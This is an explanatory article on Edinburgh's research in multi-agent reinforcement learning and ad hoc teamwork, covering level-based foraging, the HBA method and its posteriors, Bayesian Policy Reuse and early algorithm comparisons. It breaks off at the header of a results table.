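# University of Edinburgh research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, agent modelling and ad hoc teamwork

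## The research group, the problem and the basic concepts

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, agent modelling and ad hoc teamwork are connected fields of artificial intelligence that study how machines act among other decision-makers. Researchers in the School of Informatics at the University of Edinburgh have worked on all three since about 2012. Most have worked in the Autonomous Agents Research Group, which Stefano Albrecht led there before he moved to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Much of their research starts from the problem that a robot or program often has to cooperate immediately with partners whose behaviour it does not know.

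Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, illustrated the difficulty with an accident in a park. A cyclist falls, and a few strangers with no common language run to help. Someone must call an ambulance and someone must check the victim's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. Rescue robots from different makers sent to the same earthquake would be in a similar position, as would a new e-commerce program that has to deal with old software nobody can change any more.

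### Level-based foraging

A small grid world called level-based foraging illustrates the difficulty. In *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015), agents and items of food stand on a rectangular grid, and each has a level, a positive whole number. In each time step, an agent moves one square or tries to load an item. Loading works only if the levels of the agents next to the item add up to at least the item's level. An agent that loads an item receives a payoff equal to the item's level. In every other step it receives −0.01, a small time penalty.

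Suppose a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent can each reach a level-3 item in five steps. Neither can load the item alone, but together they can, because their levels add up to exactly 3. The level-1 agent is the learner, the only agent the designer trains. Somebody else built the level-2 agent. If both go to the item and load it on the sixth step, each receives a reward of 3. If only the learner goes, it stands beside the item and loses 0.01 a step until the episode (one complete run of the task) ends.

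In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's tests, the learner knew every agent's level, and therefore what its partner could do, but not which rule the partner followed. One rule sends an agent to the nearest item it can see, and another sends it to the nearest item it can load alone. If the nearest item is level 3, a level-2 partner following the first rule walks to it, and the learner should meet it there. A level-2 partner following the second rule never sets out for that item, because the item is beyond its own level. A learner that mistakes the second kind of partner for the first waits at the item for help that doesn't come, even if a level-1 item it could load by itself is a few squares away.

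### Policies, returns and equilibria

In this literature, an agent is a program, robot or person that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The rule may be as simple as "go to the nearest item" or a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) applies this process to two or more agents acting in one environment.

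The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted. Chance enters most tasks, so the theory uses the average, or expected, return. If the agents follow the policies $\pi_1$ to $\pi_n$, the expected return of agent $i$ is

$$U_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_i^{t}\right]$$

where $r_i^t$ is the agent's reward at time step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything random, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give two equivalent readings of $\gamma$. It can be the weight that makes later rewards count for less, or the probability that the task continues after each step.

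An agent among strangers has to judge them quickly as well as correctly, because delay reduces its return. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.9 in their foraging tests. At that value, two agents that load a level-3 item on the sixth step each get a return of about 1.73. If the learner needs ten extra steps to work out where its partner is going, the return falls to about 0.54. If it waits for ever, the return is −0.1.

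The usual mathematical model of such a task is a stochastic game. It has a set of states (in foraging, the agents' positions and the remaining items), a set of actions and a reward for each agent, and probabilities for the next state that depend on the current state and all the agents' actions. Every agent in a stochastic game sees the whole state. Under partial observability, an agent sees only part of the state, such as the squares near its own, so its policy has to use the history of what it has seen.

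A best response is the policy that earns the highest return against given policies of the other agents. Put one level-3 item on the left of the grid and another on the right, and let the episode be just long enough to reach one of them. Leaving aside the small charge for time, the two agents face these payoffs:

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Learner goes left | 3 each | 0 each |
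| Learner goes right | 0 each | 3 each |

The learner's best response is to go wherever its partner goes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Both agents going left is an equilibrium here, and so is both going right. Both equilibria give the same reward, and the learner can't tell from the definition which one to expect.

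An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used, two cooperating players get 3 each and two defecting players get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defection is the best response to either choice, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Researchers call this a social dilemma because each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. Albrecht and colleagues point out that foraging can also involve a conflict of interest, because each agent has a motive to reach items before the others do when only the agents that load an item receive a reward. The task is fully cooperative if every agent receives the reward for every item.

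Albrecht and Ramamoorthy doubted that an agent should rely on an equilibrium when it does not know the other agents. An equilibrium assumes perfectly rational players, which a designer can hardly count on in that situation. They turned instead to agent modelling, building a model that predicts another agent's actions, goals or beliefs from its observed behaviour. The agent then computes a best response to the model. In their method, the model consists of several types, which are hypotheses about how another agent behaves. They wrote each type as a complete policy, whereas in deep learning a type is usually a vector of numbers that a neural network computes. As the agent observes its partner, it assigns each type a probability, and these probabilities form the posterior. They acknowledged that the choice of types is the method's weak point, because the agent's plans become worse the further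 the types are from the partner's true behaviour.

People are harder to model than programs. In an interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, Albrecht said that a machine working with a person should infer what the person believes about the world and wants to achieve. He added that people make decisions using ingrained heuristics that can look irrational, whereas many AI techniques assume a rational actor.

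### Joint training, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Researchers study cooperation between agents under three sets of assumptions about the partners, and a good result under one set may mean little under another.

In joint training, one designer controls the whole team. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer use the term MARL for learning the policies of several agents, as opposed to training a single agent among others that the designer cannot control. There are practical reasons for giving each agent its own policy. A single controller for three foraging robots with six actions each would have to choose among 216 combinations at every step, and in some applications, such as driving, no central controller is available. Because the designer controls every agent, the agents can pool their observations during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. Researchers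 call this centralised training with decentralised execution. The main difficulty is that each agent learns while its partners are also changing, so what it needs to learn keeps changing.

Joint training makes the strongest assumption about partners, namely that an agent will work with the ones it trained with. In the grid with two level-3 items, a jointly trained team may settle on going left and never fail. A second team, trained in the same way from a different random start, may settle on going right. If the two teams exchange a member, both fail. Two measurements bring this out. Self-play is evaluation with the partners from an agent's own training, and cross-play is evaluation with partners from separate training. (Many authors also use "self-play" for the training method in which an agent practises with copies of itself.)

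Ad hoc teamwork drops the assumption of familiar partners. It is the problem of designing one agent that cooperates well with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. Stone and colleagues proposed a procedure for comparing two candidate agents:

1. Draw a task at random, and draw a team from a pool of possible teammates that can perform that task to a minimum standard.
2. Remove one member at random.
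3. Put the first candidate in the vacant place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second.
4. Repeat with new tasks and teams. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool.

The procedure assumes that the teammates are competent and that the candidates know the pool of teammates but not which members they will meet. The candidates may know only the members' limits, such as a top speed of two metres a second. The teammates need not know that they belong to a team, and the designer cannot improve them.

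This last restriction changes what counts as good play. In an analysis summarised by Stone and colleagues, Stone and Kraus studied two agents that take turns at a gambling machine with three arms. One agent knows each arm's average payoff and can pull any of them. Its partner can pull only the two worse arms and always picks the one with the best average so far. Acting alone, the informed agent would always pull the best arm. In a team, it may do better to pull one of the worse arms, because the partner sees the result and chooses better afterwards.

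Albrecht and Ramamoorthy objected that much of the earlier work assumed that teammates' behaviour was fixed and known and that everyone had the same payoffs. In their stricter version of the problem, the agent does not know in advance who the others are or how they behave, the agents have no prior agreements on communication, and payoffs may differ. Their agent still had some prior knowledge, because its designers supplied the types. The Edinburgh group later took up open ad hoc teamwork, in which teammates may join or leave during the task. Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, described this as a significant problem for real applications.

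Zero-shot coordination is cooperation at first meeting between agents trained separately, usually by the same known method. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, framed it as the problem of which learning rule independent designers, such as several makers of self-driving cars, should all adopt if they cannot coordinate on the finished policies. In their simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score a point if they choose the same one. If the levers are identical, they can only guess, and they succeed one time in ten. Suppose instead that matching on one of the levers is worth 0.9 points. Agents trained with copies of themselves still settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, so they score perfectly with their training partners but usually fail with agents from other training runs. Two strangers guessing among those nine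 levers would score about 0.11 points on average, but they would score 0.9 if both chose the odd lever.

Hu and colleagues introduced other-play, a method that leads agents to choose the odd lever. It trains an agent with a partner who sees the game's interchangeable parts relabelled at random, so a private convention such as "always the third lever" earns little reward. In the foraging grid, left and right are mirror images, so other-play would give agents no reason to prefer either. A third level-3 item in the middle would stand out, and both strangers would go there.

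Hu and colleagues drew two contrasts with ad hoc teamwork. First, an ad hoc agent typically learns about its teammates during the interaction. Pure zero-shot coordination is harder because there is no time for this, and the policy stays fixed after training. Second, the partner in zero-shot coordination comes from a designer who was solving the same problem, whereas an ad hoc teammate may be almost anything, including an old program or a person. A high cross-play score between agents trained by one method is therefore weak evidence about ad hoc teamwork. It may even overstate how well the method does at zero-shot coordination. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether it is sufficient to pair agents that differ only in their random starting point, given that separate designers would also differ in the details of their programs. The two literatures are still connected, and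 *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) cites the short first version of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's paper, from 2013.

### The group and its move to Singapore

Albrecht took his master's degree and doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. He did his early work on ad hoc coordination with Subramanian Ramamoorthy, who was then also in the School of Informatics. According to the Autonomous Agents Research Group's biography of him, he then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Texas at Austin with Peter Stone, the 2010 challenge's first author. The Edinburgh work therefore developed from both the game-theoretic and robotics versions of the problem.

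Back in Edinburgh, Albrecht built up a research group. Its first doctoral students started in September 2018, according to the group's *People* page. Arrasy Rahman worked on open ad hoc teamwork, Georgios Papoudakis on models of other agents under partial observability, and Filippos Christianos on how agents can explore together. Lukas Schäfer, who arrived in 2019, worked on learning from less data, and he and Christianos co-wrote the textbook with Albrecht. Elliot Fosong studied how agents with existing skills can form a new team for a new task. The postdoctoral researchers included Josiah Hanna, who joined in 2019, and Ignacio Carlucho, who joined in 2021. By 2022 the group was large enough that the overview by Ahmed and colleagues had seventeen authors. The overview also covers work on self-driving cars with the company Five AI and on warehouse robots with Dematic.

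The group gives January 2025 as the end of Albrecht's supervision of seven doctoral students. Fosong's entry runs to March 2025, postdoctoral researcher Alper Demir's to July 2025, and that of Balint Gyevnar, who worked on explanations for self-driving cars, to January 2026. Albrecht meanwhile became director of AI at DeepFlow, a London start-up. He told TalkRL that DeepFlow's software breaks a business project into tasks and assigns them to AI agents and human workers.

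Albrecht is now an associate professor in the College of Computing and Data Science at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The Autonomous Agents Research Group has kept its name there, but it has new doctoral students and works more on agents built on large language models. Its old Edinburgh home page still describes it as part of the School of Informatics. A 2025 or 2026 paper with Albrecht's name on it may come from Edinburgh, DeepFlow or Singapore, and readers can tell which only from the affiliations listed on the paper.

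Michael Herrmann and David Abel lectured on multi-agent reinforcement learning in Edinburgh's 2025 reinforcement learning course. Their slides, *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build on earlier slides by Albrecht, Christianos, Schäfer and Leonard Hinckeldey, one of the seven students. Abel is a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and an honorary fellow at Edinburgh.

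### Kinds of evidence

The evidence from the Edinburgh work and related research includes proofs and experiments. A proof about how beliefs develop holds for every game that meets its assumptions, but its practical value depends on how often real partners meet them. Experiments in small games test a method on programs with known rules, so the experimenters can check whether it identified the right program. Experiments with human players test it on behaviour that nobody programmed, though in games much simpler than most of the work people do.

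Deep-learning experiments handle larger tasks and partner types that nobody specified by hand. The partners usually come from the same laboratory as the learner, so a high score shows only that the learner can adapt to partners of that sort. Researchers who work on generating partners try to address this limit by widening the range of partners a learner meets in training. Their results depend on which partners they hold back for the test.

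Benchmark comparisons of joint training show which methods produce good teams on the same tasks under the same conditions. They do not test how agents work with unfamiliar partners, because every agent keeps the partners it trained with. Simulated warehouses and homes, and teams of language models, are closer to real jobs. They can show whether a method still works at that scale and level of detail, but only for what the simulator includes. Surveys show which assumptions many studies share, and therefore which kinds of partners hardly any studies have tested, but they add no new measurements.

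## Theory: choosing actions from beliefs about how others behave

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy based their method on the stochastic Bayesian game, a mathematical model in which a learner can know the rules of a task without knowing how the other players behave. The model combines two older ones. It starts from the Bayesian game, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 and in which each player has private information called its type. It adds states and the passage of time, which come from the stochastic game, a model without types.

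### The stochastic Bayesian game

The game keeps the states, actions, payoffs and transition function (the probabilities of each next state) of a stochastic game. One state is the initial state, and some are terminal states, in which the task is complete. A player's payoff may now also depend on its own type. Three parts are new:

- a type space for each player, which contains the ways that player might behave
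- a strategy for each player, which gives every action a probability based on the player's type and the history so far

- a type distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of types

At every time step, the game draws a type for each player, and each player learns only its own. The players then choose actions, receive payoffs and move to the next state, until they reach a terminal state. In level-based foraging, one type is "go to the nearest visible item", and the terminal states are those with no items left.

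Because a strategy can use the whole history, a type can be a program that learns, or even one that models the learner. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, suggest treating a type as a black box that maps the history to action probabilities. They call a type distribution pure if every player keeps one type throughout, and mixed if types can change at random from step to step. A mixed distribution can describe a malfunctioning robot, or a person who switches between several simple habits.

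The learner sees every state and every past action. It knows all parts of the game except the other players' type spaces and the type distribution. The theory therefore leaves out partial observability, which would require far more computation.

### Flexibility and efficiency

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measure an ad hoc agent in two ways. Flexibility is the average probability that it completes the task. Efficiency is its average payoff per time step in the runs it completes. If the agent may face $m$ different type distributions, its flexibility $F$ and efficiency $E$ are

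$$F=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}p_k$$

$$E=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\text{avg}_k\left[\frac{(\text{total payoff})^{r_1}}{(\text{number of steps})^{r_2}}\right]$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that a run under the $k$-th distribution reaches a terminal state, and $\text{avg}_k$ is the expected value over only those runs that do. The exponents $r_1$ and $r_2$ set the relative importance of payoff and time, and both were 1 in the foraging tests.

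In a grid whose only item is level 3, if two agents load the item on the sixth step, the learner's payoffs add up to 2.95, an average of about 0.49 a step. If loading takes ten more steps, the average drops to about 0.18. Efficiency excludes runs in which the learner waits forever, but those runs lower flexibility. Both measures matter because an agent could look efficient while failing most of its tasks.

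The ad hoc coordination problem is to maximise flexibility and efficiency when the agent does not know the other players' type spaces. Computing these two measures exactly is feasible only in the simplest games, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy estimate them by playing many runs, each with a randomly drawn type distribution.

### Deriving the method

Harsanyi solved Bayesian games by assuming that all players know the type spaces and the type distribution. Each player can then choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff over the types the others may have. If everyone does so, the result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The assumption was controversial at the time, according to a conversation with the game theorist Reinhard Selten that Albrecht and colleagues cite.

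An agent among unfamiliar agents cannot make that assumption. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy adapted Harsanyi's formula for one player's choice to this case. Their learner cannot know the true type spaces or the type distribution, so it uses a list of hypothesised types supplied by the user and a posterior computed from the history. They also replaced immediate payoff with long-run payoff, using the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning over many steps. They called the result Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA).

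With one partner, the posterior probability of type $\theta$ after history $H^t$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(\theta\mid H^t)=\frac{L(H^t\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}L(H^t\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the prior, the probability the learner assigns to type $\theta$ before it has seen anything. $L$ is the likelihood, which in the standard version is the product of the probabilities that $\theta$ assigns to the actions the partner took.

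The learner then works out the expected long-run payoff of each of its own actions $a$ in state $s$ after history $H$:

$$E_s^{a}(H)=\sum_{\theta}\Pr(\theta\mid H)\sum_{b}\pi(H,b,\theta)\,Q_s^{(a,b)}(H)$$

$$Q_s^{(a,b)}(H)=\sum_{s'}T(s,(a,b),s')\Big[u(s,(a,b))+\gamma\max_{a'}E_{s'}^{a'}(H')\Big]$$

In these formulas, $b$ is the partner's action, $\pi(H,b,\theta)$ is the probability that a partner of type $\theta$ takes it, $T$ is the transition function, $u$ is the learner's payoff, and $H'$ is the history with the new step added. In effect, the learner builds a tree of possible futures, weights the payoffs on each branch by its probability, and takes the action with the highest total. The tree grows exponentially with planning depth, so practical versions stop at a fixed depth or sample some branches.

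### A worked example

Suppose that the learner is level 2 and its partner level 1, and that they play a series of short rounds on a fresh grid. In each round the learner has time to reach only one item. It can load a level-2 item alone for a certain payoff of 2. Or it can go to a level-3 item, which pays 3 if the partner comes too and nothing if it doesn't. (The small charge for time is left out.)

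The list contains two types. A "helper" goes to the level-3 item with probability 0.8 in each round, and a "loner" does so with probability 0.3. The learner starts with equal priors. If the partner goes to the level-3 item twice, the probability that it is a helper becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8^2}{0.5\times0.8^2+0.5\times0.3^2}=\frac{0.64}{0.73}\approx0.88$$

and the loner is left with 0.12. The chance that the partner comes again is then $0.88\times0.8+0.12\times0.3$, or about 0.74, so the level-3 item is worth about 2.22 to the learner.

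| Partner's behaviour so far | Probability of helper | Chance that it comes next | Expected payoff of level-3 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing seen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| Came once | 0.73 | 0.66 | 1.99 |
| Came twice | 0.88 | 0.74 | 2.22 |
| Came twice, then stayed away | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.91 |

The learner takes the safe item in the first two rounds and switches to the level-3 item in the third. If the partner then stays away, the learner goes back to the safe item. Looking further ahead would not change these choices, because the learner's action affects neither the next grid nor what it can observe, whereas in most games it affects both.

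### Why a best response and not an equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players in an infinitely repeated game, each with its own beliefs about the others' strategies. They proved that Bayesian updating eventually leads to accurate predictions of play if, roughly, each player's beliefs give positive probability to everything that can really happen. If all the players also maximise their expected payoffs, they end up playing a Nash equilibrium.

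Albrecht and Ramamoorthy adopted the result about prediction. They noted that HBA players facing one another would converge to an equilibrium if everyone's list contained the true types, but they did not make this their aim. They doubted that strangers are perfectly rational, and pointed out that a game may have several equilibria, some worse than others, and that an equilibrium need not specify what to do after a player departs from it. Albrecht and colleagues add that an equilibrium prescribes behaviour for every player, whereas the designer controls only one. A best response requires only a prediction of what the others will do, whether or not their behaviour is sensible.

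A learner can predict its partner's actions accurately without identifying the partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a partner that could be one of two types, both of which cooperate if the learner cooperated in the previous round. If the learner defects, one type has a 10% chance of defecting permanently from then on, and the other has a 50% chance. A learner that always cooperates predicts its partner perfectly but never finds out which type it is facing.

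That ignorance can lower the learner's payoff. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier and a discount factor of 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 30. Constant defection is worth about 31 against the 10% type but only about 17 against the 50% type. A learner with equal priors therefore calculates that it should never defect, and it misses the better policy if the partner is the 10% type. In their original paper, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy concluded that HBA becomes optimally efficient when the other players' types are on its list and always learn the same thing from the same history. They assumed that HBA eventually knows the types, but this example shows that it may not.

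HBA accounts for the value of information. In the 2015 version, the learner also updates its beliefs inside the futures it imagines, so it may choose an action to learn from the partner's reaction. In the example, it calculates that it would lose more by getting the information than it would gain from using it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) notes more generally that a Bayes-optimal agent may not learn to act optimally among unknown agents, even when its prior includes the truth. The paper's remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. If all agents do this over the class of environments defined in the paper, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

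### Three ways to compute the posterior

*On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019), which first appeared in 2014, compares the product of action probabilities with two alternative likelihoods. The 2015 article repeats and refines the results, all of which assume that the true types are on the learner's list.

The product posterior suits partners that keep one type, which is called a pure type distribution. In that case, if every type on the list has a positive prior, the learner's predictions eventually get arbitrarily close to the truth. The proof extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to games with many states by adding an imaginary player whose actions are the changes of state.

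The product posterior may fail if types can change. Suppose that type A always plays A, type B always plays B, and a fair coin toss picks the partner's type at every step. Once the partner has played both actions, each type has assigned probability zero to one of them, so both products are zero and the posterior is undefined. The product can also penalise errors too heavily when the partner never changes. A type that is accurate in most of the grid permanently loses all its probability after a single move to which it assigned probability zero.

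The sum posterior adds the action probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the coin-toss case, each type gains one point for every step on which the partner played its action, and the probabilities correctly settle at one half each. But the sum posterior is poor at ruling out wrong types. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the list contains the true type and a type that plays A or B at random. The true type gains 1 a step and the random type 0.5, so their probabilities settle at 2/3 and 1/3 however long the game lasts. The product posterior would give the true type about 0.97 after five steps. In the foraging example, a learner with a sum posterior that met a true helper would end up giving the helper type a probability of only about 0.64.

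Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proved that the sum posterior learns any pure or mixed distribution if the players' types are independent of one another and two quantities fall to zero over time. Average overlap measures how far the types choose the same actions, and average stochasticity measures how random their choices are. In the case that ends at 2/3, overlap is 0.75 and stochasticity is 0.5. The condition allows early randomness, as in a demonstration where three types that learn by reinforcement explored at first and gradually stopped.

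They argue that designers should keep overlap low anyway, since types that behave alike waste computation. This is harder in practice than in theory. In foraging, for example, one type may go to the nearest item and another to the nearest item it can load alone. The two types make the same moves whenever an agent can load the nearest item alone. People may always act somewhat randomly.

The correlated posterior assigns probabilities to whole combinations of types, whereas the other two treat each player's type separately. Suppose that two other players are each of type A or type B, and that they never have the same type. The sum posterior gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, while the correlated posterior correctly gives 0.5 to each of the two that occur. The correlated posterior requires the same conditions on overlap and stochasticity. With a single partner it is identical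 to the sum posterior, so it also ends at 2/3 in the case above. With four teammates and ten possible types each, the learner must track 10,000 combinations instead of 40 separate probabilities.

| Posterior | What it learns, if the true types are on the list | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Correct predictions, if each player keeps one type and all priors are positive | Types change at random: the posterior becomes undefined |
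| Sum | Any distribution of independent types, if overlap and stochasticity fall to zero | One type is random: it keeps a probability of 1/3 although it is false |
| Correlated | Any distribution, including linked types, under the same conditions | The same case as for the sum posterior |

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's original paper also includes a version of the sum that gives recent actions more weight, so the learner detects a change of type sooner.

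These results all concern the long run. They do not establish how many steps the learner needs, which matters more for an agent that has to cooperate immediately. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy listed finite-time error bounds as an open problem.

### When the listed types are wrong

A learner's list of possible types can be wrong but still good enough for the task. To find out when, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simplified the aim so that the learner receives 1 for completing the task and nothing otherwise, which means only completion and, with discounting, speed matter. They then compared an informed learner, which always knows everyone's current and future types, with an ordinary learner that relies on its list and its posterior.

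In their example, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the learner has to match the partner's action once to complete the task. One list contains the types "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Both types are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" for the second step, so the learner succeeds by then at the latest. Another list contains only "right, left, repeated". A learner with this list predicts the wrong action at every step and never completes the task.

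Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call the second kind of list critical. It can lead the learner into a set of states that it never leaves, where it keeps choosing actions that it expects to work while other actions would really complete the task. They set out four guarantees for the ordinary learner, from weakest to strongest:

1. It has some chance of completing the task if the informed learner has.
2. It is certain to complete the task if the informed learner is.
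3. It is at least as likely to complete the task as the informed learner.
4. It is at least as likely to complete the task within any given number of steps.

The weaker guarantees hold if the list is not critical and the learner's choices stay within certain limits. For instance, without discounting, the learner is as likely to succeed as the informed learner if it only picks actions that the informed learner might also pick.

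The strongest guarantee holds if there is a probabilistic bisimulation between the two processes. This sorts the states into groups so that both processes start in the same group, no group mixes terminal and non-terminal states, and from any group both processes move to each group with the same probability. The two learners then complete the task with equal probability in any given number of steps, even if the predictions are wrong. For example, a partner might walk round the north side of an obstacle while the list contains only a type that takes an equally long route round the south side. The learner mispredicts many of the partner's steps but still meets it at the item on time.

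Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call such a list optimal and note that efficient model-checking programs can test for a bisimulation. But the informed learner is defined by the true types, so whoever runs the test must have them. A designer can use the test to check whether a short list is adequate for a larger set of known behaviours, but a learner in the middle of a task cannot use it to check whether its list suits an unfamiliar agent. The test also covers only whether the learner completes the task, not whether it earns the highest payoff.

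### Who supplies the list?

The main objection to HBA is that somebody has to list the ways a partner might behave, and this knowledge is also missing when the agent does not know how its partner behaves.

The posterior does not show when every type on the list is wrong, because its probabilities add up to one whatever types are listed. Albrecht and colleagues write that it measures how likely the types are relative to one another and is "no measure of truth". In the foraging example, suppose that the partner actually goes to the level-3 item with probability 0.6. Neither the helper nor the loner type matches this behaviour, but the helper fits slightly better, so the learner becomes almost certain of it as evidence accumulates over many rounds. It then values the level-3 item at 2.4 when the true value is 1.8, and keeps giving up the safe payoff of 2.

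Albrecht and colleagues reply that an expert can write the types, a program can generate them from the description of the game, or a learning method can extract them from records of past behaviour. They expect the list to be only partly right. The original paper adds conceptual types, which start without any particular behaviour. The designer specifies which situations probably look alike to the partner, and the conceptual type predicts that the partner will do what it recently did in similar ones. If such a model eventually learns the partner's true behaviour, a critical list stops being critical. The 2015 article also includes a statistical test that lets the learner reject a type during play.

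The reply only partly answers the objection. A model that learns from scratch needs time, which an agent among unfamiliar agents lacks, and rejecting a type does not produce a better one. The convergence proofs assume that the true type is on the list, and checking the bisimulation condition requires knowing the true types. The theory offers no general guarantee for a partner that nobody anticipated, so whether a short list is good enough has to be tested by experiment.

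A complete list is hard to construct even in principle. If the partner also reasons about the learner, its behaviour depends on the learner's beliefs, so the learner's list must include strategies that respond to that same list. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Several impossibility results show that, for certain games and conditions, players cannot both predict correctly and play optimally given their beliefs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that avoids the problem. The class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. The construction uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that a program can query about the behaviour of programs that use the same device, including its own behaviour.

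Their result shows that a list can be both very broad and consistent, but it does not give designers a list they can use. The strategies are "limit-computable", meaning a program can approximate them ever more closely but cannot in general tell how close it is.

### Bayesian Policy Reuse

HBA plans its response step by step, which takes a lot of computation. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) avoids most of that computation by having the agent choose from a library of finished policies. The method is intended for short tasks, such as adjusting a public information screen to each new visitor before the visitor gives up. Hawasly and Ramamoorthy were at Edinburgh's School of Informatics, and Rosman was in South Africa.

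In their method a type is a group of tasks, not a partner's policy. Two tasks belong to the same type if every policy in the library earns nearly the same return on both. The partner or user is simply part of the task. The method works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the agent runs every policy in the library on every known type. It records the returns and the signals it observes.
2. Faced with a new task, it chooses a policy according to its current belief about the type.
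3. It follows that policy for a whole episode and receives a signal, such as the total return.
4. It updates the belief and chooses again.

The update is Bayes' rule again. If the agent ran policy $\pi^t$ in episode $t$ and received signal $\sigma^t$, its belief in type $\tau$ becomes

$$\beta^{t}(\tau)\propto P(\sigma^{t}\mid\tau,\pi^{t})\,\beta^{t-1}(\tau)$$

Rosman and colleagues illustrate this with a robot golfer that has four clubs and three shots. It can't measure the distance to the hole, and sees only roughly how far each ball lands from it. It has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. The new hole is 179 yards away. The first shot, with a club that averages 215 yards, goes 35 yards too far. This miss best fits the 170-yard practice hole, so the robot changes to the club that suited that hole. That club averages 180 yards and is the right choice, which the robot makes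 without trying the other two clubs.

The agent can thus learn something about every policy in the library from one trial. In a simulated wildlife reserve, a base station had to find poachers by sending a drone to one of 68 locations at a time. Several versions of the method settled on a type within about 15 flights. A standard trial-and-error method, which learned only about the location it had just tried, took longer. Results depended a good deal on the rule for choosing policies, and two of the six versions had not settled after 50 flights.

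In a simulated telephone service with 20 language models, the agent lost least when it could observe every change in the caller's state and most when it saw only the final outcome of each call. With enough calls, it found the right model in either case.

HBA can change its behaviour after a single action by its partner and can compute responses that nobody prepared in advance, but it needs a model of the task and a complete policy for each type. Bayesian Policy Reuse needs neither while it is running, and its updates take little computation. However, it follows one policy for a whole episode, so it is better suited to repeated interactions with the same user than to a single encounter with a stranger. It can also do no better than the best policy in its library, and Rosman and colleagues measure its losses against that policy, not against the best possible one.

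Both methods have the same weakness. Rosman and colleagues assume that during preparation the agent meets the types it will need later. When they prepared it on only some of the tasks, its losses fell as the library grew or as it had more episodes to adapt. A designer who cannot foresee many kinds of partner therefore has to give the agent more time with each one.

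## Experiments in small games, against programs and people

Researchers designed most early multi-agent learning algorithms for groups in which every agent runs the same program, and an agent among strangers cannot count on that. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, therefore put five such algorithms into mixed teams in which every member kept learning:

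- Joint Action Learning (JAL) counts how often the other players choose each action and picks the action that pays best against those frequencies.
- Conditional Joint Action Learning (CJAL) keeps separate counts for each of its own actions, so it can notice that others respond to what it does.
- WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast") shifts its own action probabilities in small steps, and takes larger steps when it seems to be losing.
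- Regret matching moves towards actions that would have paid more in the past.
- Nash Q-learning learns everybody's payoffs and plays its part of a Nash equilibrium, whatever the others do.

### No clear winner in mixed teams

In the two-player games, each player had two actions and ranked the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), without ties. There are 78 structurally different games of this kind. The players agree on the best outcome in 21 of them, and in the other 57 they disagree and have to compromise. Each play lasted 100,000 rounds. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy then ran 500 random three-player games, using a modified version of the comparison procedure proposed by Stone and colleagues.

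The table averages all three parts. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. It is welfare-optimal if the players' payoffs add up to nearly the highest possible total.

| Algorithm | Payoff, as a share of the maximum | Ended in a Nash equilibrium | Pareto-optimal | Welfare-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
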